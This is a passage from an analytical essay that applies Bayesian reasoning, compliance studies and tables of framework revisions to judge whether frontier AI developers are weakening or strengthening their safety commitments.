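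Repairs are much faster in AI than they were for the space shuttle. A Thiokol engineer warned in 1985 that several of the long-term solutions for the shuttle's seals would take years, so NASA had to choose between grounding the shuttle and flying with the fault. Anthropic has built an improved classifier in under an hour, though deploying one can take days. Releasing a model with a known jailbreak is therefore less reckless than launching a shuttle with a known faulty seal, if the company can fix the jailbreak before anyone does serious harm. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the company publishes them.

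Outsiders can also see more of what AI companies decide. NASA's own senior managers didn't know about its waivers, while critics have often criticized a changed AI safety framework in detail within days. But NASA recovered its boosters after each flight and could examine the burned O-rings. An AI company may never find out that someone has misused its model, so it may not get the kind of warnings that NASA received and explained away.

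The most important difference between NASA's case and Anthropic's is competition. Grounding the shuttle would have removed the danger to the crew, so Mulloy could not have defended his waivers with Anthropic's argument that one company pausing alone may achieve little. That argument does not excuse lenient readings of test results or late safety reports, because a company can test and report honestly whatever its rivals do.

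## How much should these episodes change one's mind?

Bayes' theorem is a rule for how far new evidence should change an existing opinion. Suppose a reader thinks a company is twice as likely to be drifting as to be careful, then learns that it took a precaution that careful companies take three times as often as drifting ones. The likelihood ratio is three, so the reader's odds should shift from 2:1 in favour of drift to 3:2 in favour of care. If drifting companies took the precaution just as often as careful ones, the odds would not change, however impressive the precaution was.

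### A worked example with three hypotheses

A choice between "drift" and "care" is too crude for companies that have strengthened their safeguards against misuse while weakening their promises about future models. Three hypotheses fit the debate better:

- **General erosion:** the company is lowering most of its important standards, and its escalations are exceptions.
- **Selective tightening:** the company strengthens safeguards that are cheap or visible and weakens promises that would be expensive to keep.
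- **Calibrated caution:** the company raises its standards when the evidence of danger warrants it, even at high cost, and loosens only rules that have proved unnecessary or unworkable.

Different companies may fit different hypotheses, and Anthropic's behaviour is little evidence about xAI's.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They rest on two assumptions. The first is that an eroding company would sometimes announce an escalation, perhaps for publicity, but the other two kinds of company would do so much more often. The second is that a careful company might withdraw a pause commitment it had come to think unworkable, but this would be fairly unusual.

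| | General erosion | Selective tightening | Calibrated caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Chance of seeing announced escalations | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the escalations | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Chance of seeing loosened pause commitments | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability after both | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The third row is each starting probability multiplied by the chance below it, which gives 0.12, 0.28 and 0.225, then divided by the sum of those products, 0.625. The last row repeats the calculation, starting from the probabilities in the third row.

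With these inputs, the escalations cut the probability of general erosion by about half. They barely help distinguish selective tightening from calibrated caution, because the likelihood ratio between those two is only 0.9 to 0.8. The loosened pause commitments help much more, with a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 in favour of selective tightening.

Whether the episodes count against "drift" therefore depends on whether the word covers selective tightening. Someone who uses it only for general erosion should lower their confidence in drift from 0.40 to 0.27. Someone who thinks that weaker promises about the worst dangers outweigh better classifiers would count the first two hypotheses as drift. That person's confidence starts at 0.75, falls to 0.64 after the escalations, and ends slightly higher than it started, at 0.81.

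### How the answer changes with other inputs

The next table shows the probabilities after both pieces of evidence when only one input changes. The last row instead adds a third piece of evidence.

| Change | General erosion | Selective tightening | Calibrated caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| A trusting start (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| A suspicious start (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
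| Selective tightening starts at only 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| An eroding company announces escalations more often (0.65 instead of 0.3) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| A careful company withdraws pause commitments more often (0.6 instead of 0.3) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| A costly precaution as well (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Selective tightening ends up the most probable hypothesis in most rows, but it describes what the companies did, so it is bound to fit the evidence well. A hypothesis constructed after seeing the record deserves a lower starting probability than one that predicted it. If selective tightening starts at 0.10 and the other two hypotheses share the rest in their original proportions, it ends up the least probable of the three.

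In the last row, a single costly precaution doubles the probability of calibrated caution. Anthropic's six-week delay in training is the nearest real example, but it would have this much effect only if Anthropic lost a lot by waiting. If it lost little, the other two kinds of company might have waited too, and the three chances of seeing a delay would be closer together.

### Counting the same evidence several times

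Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Claude Mythos Preview probably shouldn't be treated as three separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying by the same chances three times would nearly rule out general erosion, cutting its probability from 0.40 to about 0.03.

That calculation is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one escalation doesn't make the next more likely. These episodes don't meet that condition. Two came from the same company, and the other came from its closest rival eight weeks after the first and concerned the same danger. OpenAI's staff could see that Anthropic had launched a successful product under stricter safeguards, which made it easier for them to do the same. The next escalation is also cheaper for a company that has already built classifiers and hired people to run them.

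Suppose instead that after the first escalation, each later one has a 0.8 chance of happening at an eroding company and a 0.95 chance at the other two kinds. After three escalations, the probability of general erosion is then 0.14. The second and third escalations still lower it, but far less than the first.

Critics can make the same mistake with the loosenings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. The four companies compete, and each can cite the others' retreat as a reason for its own. The institute's reviewers complained that a company need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors don't. Counting the four changes as independent events would therefore overstate the evidence, cutting the probability of calibrated caution from 0.36 to under 0.02.

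### The decisions nobody records

Companies announce that they have tightened safeguards because doing so looks good and because users notice new restrictions. They rarely announce that they considered a stricter safeguard and decided against it, and nobody keeps a list of the times a developer could have tightened its standards but did not. Outsiders only know that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 stayed in the lower tier despite worrying scores because the companies published those scores.

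Without that list, a few escalations can make a company look more careful than it is. Suppose an eroding company has only a 10% chance of adopting the stricter safeguard on each occasion that calls for it. After ten such occasions, the chance that it has escalated at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If outsiders see only the escalations, 0.65 may therefore be a better input than 0.3 for an eroding company, and using it makes general erosion the most probable of the three by a small margin.

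Some of this selection can be measured. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the published versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them. He compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and called the change silent if readers could not learn from that account which commitment had changed and in which direction. By this standard, 64% of important changes were silent. If a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%.

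Companies also made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In the revisions that came with an account of the changes, weakenings outnumbered strengthenings by about 3.5 to 1, but among the changes those accounts clearly identified, the ratio was only about 2.2 to 1. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for example, silently removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind dropped the example of a twofold acceleration from its threshold for AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

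Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes, since the people who write changelogs may be proud of what they added. He also found that a marked-up copy of the new text solves most of the problem. Anthropic publishes such copies for most of its revisions, but not the largest ones.

Critics select their evidence too. In *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI lists broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies. Every entry may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from the list what share of their promises the companies broke, because it leaves out the ones they kept.

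### Do developers keep their commitments?

A better test would start with a complete list of promises and check each one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of this kind. It divides the eight commitments companies had made to the White House since 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scores 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53.3%. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7% and Apple 13.3%.

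The results varied greatly by promise. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. The average score for protecting model weights was about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. This looks like selective tightening, in which companies keep the promises that are easy and visible. But a company scored zero whenever the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept promises without disclosing it.

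The scores can also be too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. The study cannot separate what companies did because of their promises from what they would have done anyway. Its evidence ends before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, so it is more useful for choosing a starting probability than for judging the episodes.

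The Midas Project checked whether sixteen companies had kept the promises they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. By February 2025 most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully done so, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). This standard is demanding because a company that missed one part of its promises counts the same as one that did almost nothing.

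Compliance with the safety frameworks is harder to count because many promises are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. A company can hardly break such a promise, so keeping it is almost no evidence of caution.

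Because a company can also comply by loosening the rule, compliance figures need to be read alongside the revisions, which Zhu counted:

| Developer and revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first framework to second | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, two revisions | 23 | 17 | 19 |
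| Meta, one revision | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Across all the revisions, 75% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them. This is the critics' best numerical evidence, but it leaves out new commitments. If those count as tightening, about 250 changes tightened the standards and 230 loosened them. Meta alone made 57 of the new commitments. At Anthropic and OpenAI, loosening changes still well outnumber tightening ones, even with new commitments included.

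These counts give every change equal weight, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. A Claude model assisted with the first round of coding, other runs and versions of Claude served as checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The coders agreed fairly well on whether a change was a weakening and less well on whether a company had announced it. Many of the 56 loosenings in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite follow from one decision, to stop making promises that applied regardless of what competitors did, so the 56 amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

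None of these studies establishes how often frontier developers follow their frameworks when doing so is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited and that no standardised external audits existed. The Future of Life Institute admits it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful. Outside scrutiny may soon improve. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish.

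### Rating the episodes

Until such audits exist, outsiders have to judge each episode by its features. Six of them affect how strongly an escalation favours calibrated caution over the alternatives:

- **Voluntary:** the company could have chosen otherwise. An action that a government or the company's own rules compelled reveals less about its judgement at the time.
- **Costly:** the company gave up something that a less careful one would have kept.
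- **Specified in advance:** a published rule set out when the company would act and what it would do, so it could not choose a convenient occasion.
- **Checked from outside:** people who do not work for the company confirmed the danger, the safeguards or both.
- **Lasting:** the protection survived after public attention had moved on.
- **Not offset:** the company did not loosen a related protection at about the same time, or earlier in a way that made the escalation smaller than it would have been.

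| Episode | Voluntary | Costly | Specified in advance | Checked from outside | Lasting | Not offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| High biological designation for ChatGPT agent | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| High cyber designation for GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hold on Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Probably | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
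| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Yes | Probably | No | No | Too early to tell | No |

A different reading of the evidence could move several of these ratings by one step. The cost ratings are the least certain, since only Anthropic knows whether it had the chips to sell Mythos Preview widely. The hold gets "partly" for lasting because it ended after nine weeks for most of the model's abilities but continues for its unrestricted cyber skills. It gets "partly" for outside checks because the UK AI Security Institute confirmed the danger, but Anthropic alone decided that its condition for release had been met.

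The training delay gets "no" in the last column because Anthropic had already withdrawn the rules that might have required a much longer pause. GPT-5.3-Codex gets the same rating because, in the document that announced the label, OpenAI also narrowed the duties that came with it. Opus 4 gets a better rating because, although Anthropic had just narrowed part of the ASL-3 security standard, what remained was still much stricter than ASL-2.

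No episode passes every test, and it would be hard for one to do so, because a company that follows its own rule has less choice about how to act. The table contains no precaution that was both specified in advance and very costly. A pause that a company made because its published policy required it, while its rivals continued, would be an example, and would be very hard to explain as selective tightening.

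The absence of such a case is only weak evidence against the companies, because until recently they could argue that no model was dangerous enough to require a pause. The evidence becomes stronger if they remove each rule that would require a pause before it applies.

### How defenders and critics weigh the same facts

Defenders and critics of the companies agree on most of what happened. Few critics deny that the classifiers made Claude harder to misuse, and defenders accept that Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely Anthropic would have been to withdraw it if the company were careful.

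A defender who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would not be very surprised to see a careful company drop a promise to pause, since it would rather do that than keep a promise it did not expect to honour. GovAI took roughly this position. On this view, the safeguards on existing models matter most because they reduce the danger now.

A critic replies that a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing becomes unattractive. Many people had supported Anthropic, or chosen to work there, partly because they believed the promise. If the company can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, its next commitment deserves less trust. The critic can accept that it would be unwise for Anthropic to pause alone and still hold the company responsible for letting people rely on the promise.

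In the worked example, this disagreement is about the 0.3 chance that a careful company would loosen its pause commitments. A defender might raise that figure to 0.6, which would put the probability of calibrated caution at 0.32, while a critic might lower it to 0.1 and get 0.07. They could differ this much while agreeing on every other number, and another announced escalation would do little to bring their estimates closer.

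Defenders and critics also disagree about how to interpret the companies' calls for a shared slowdown. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if many companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that each could verify. A defender sees this as the only kind of pause that would work, while a critic sees a promise that requires nothing of either company until everyone else has agreed to it.

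Critics who expected Anthropic never to slow down alone have to explain why it delayed training, even briefly. The delay is also awkward for defenders who argued that slowing down alone achieves little, since they have to explain why it was worth doing for six weeks but not for longer. A delay beyond January would be harder to reconcile with selective tightening, especially if Anthropic published what it was waiting for and let outsiders check whether that had happened.
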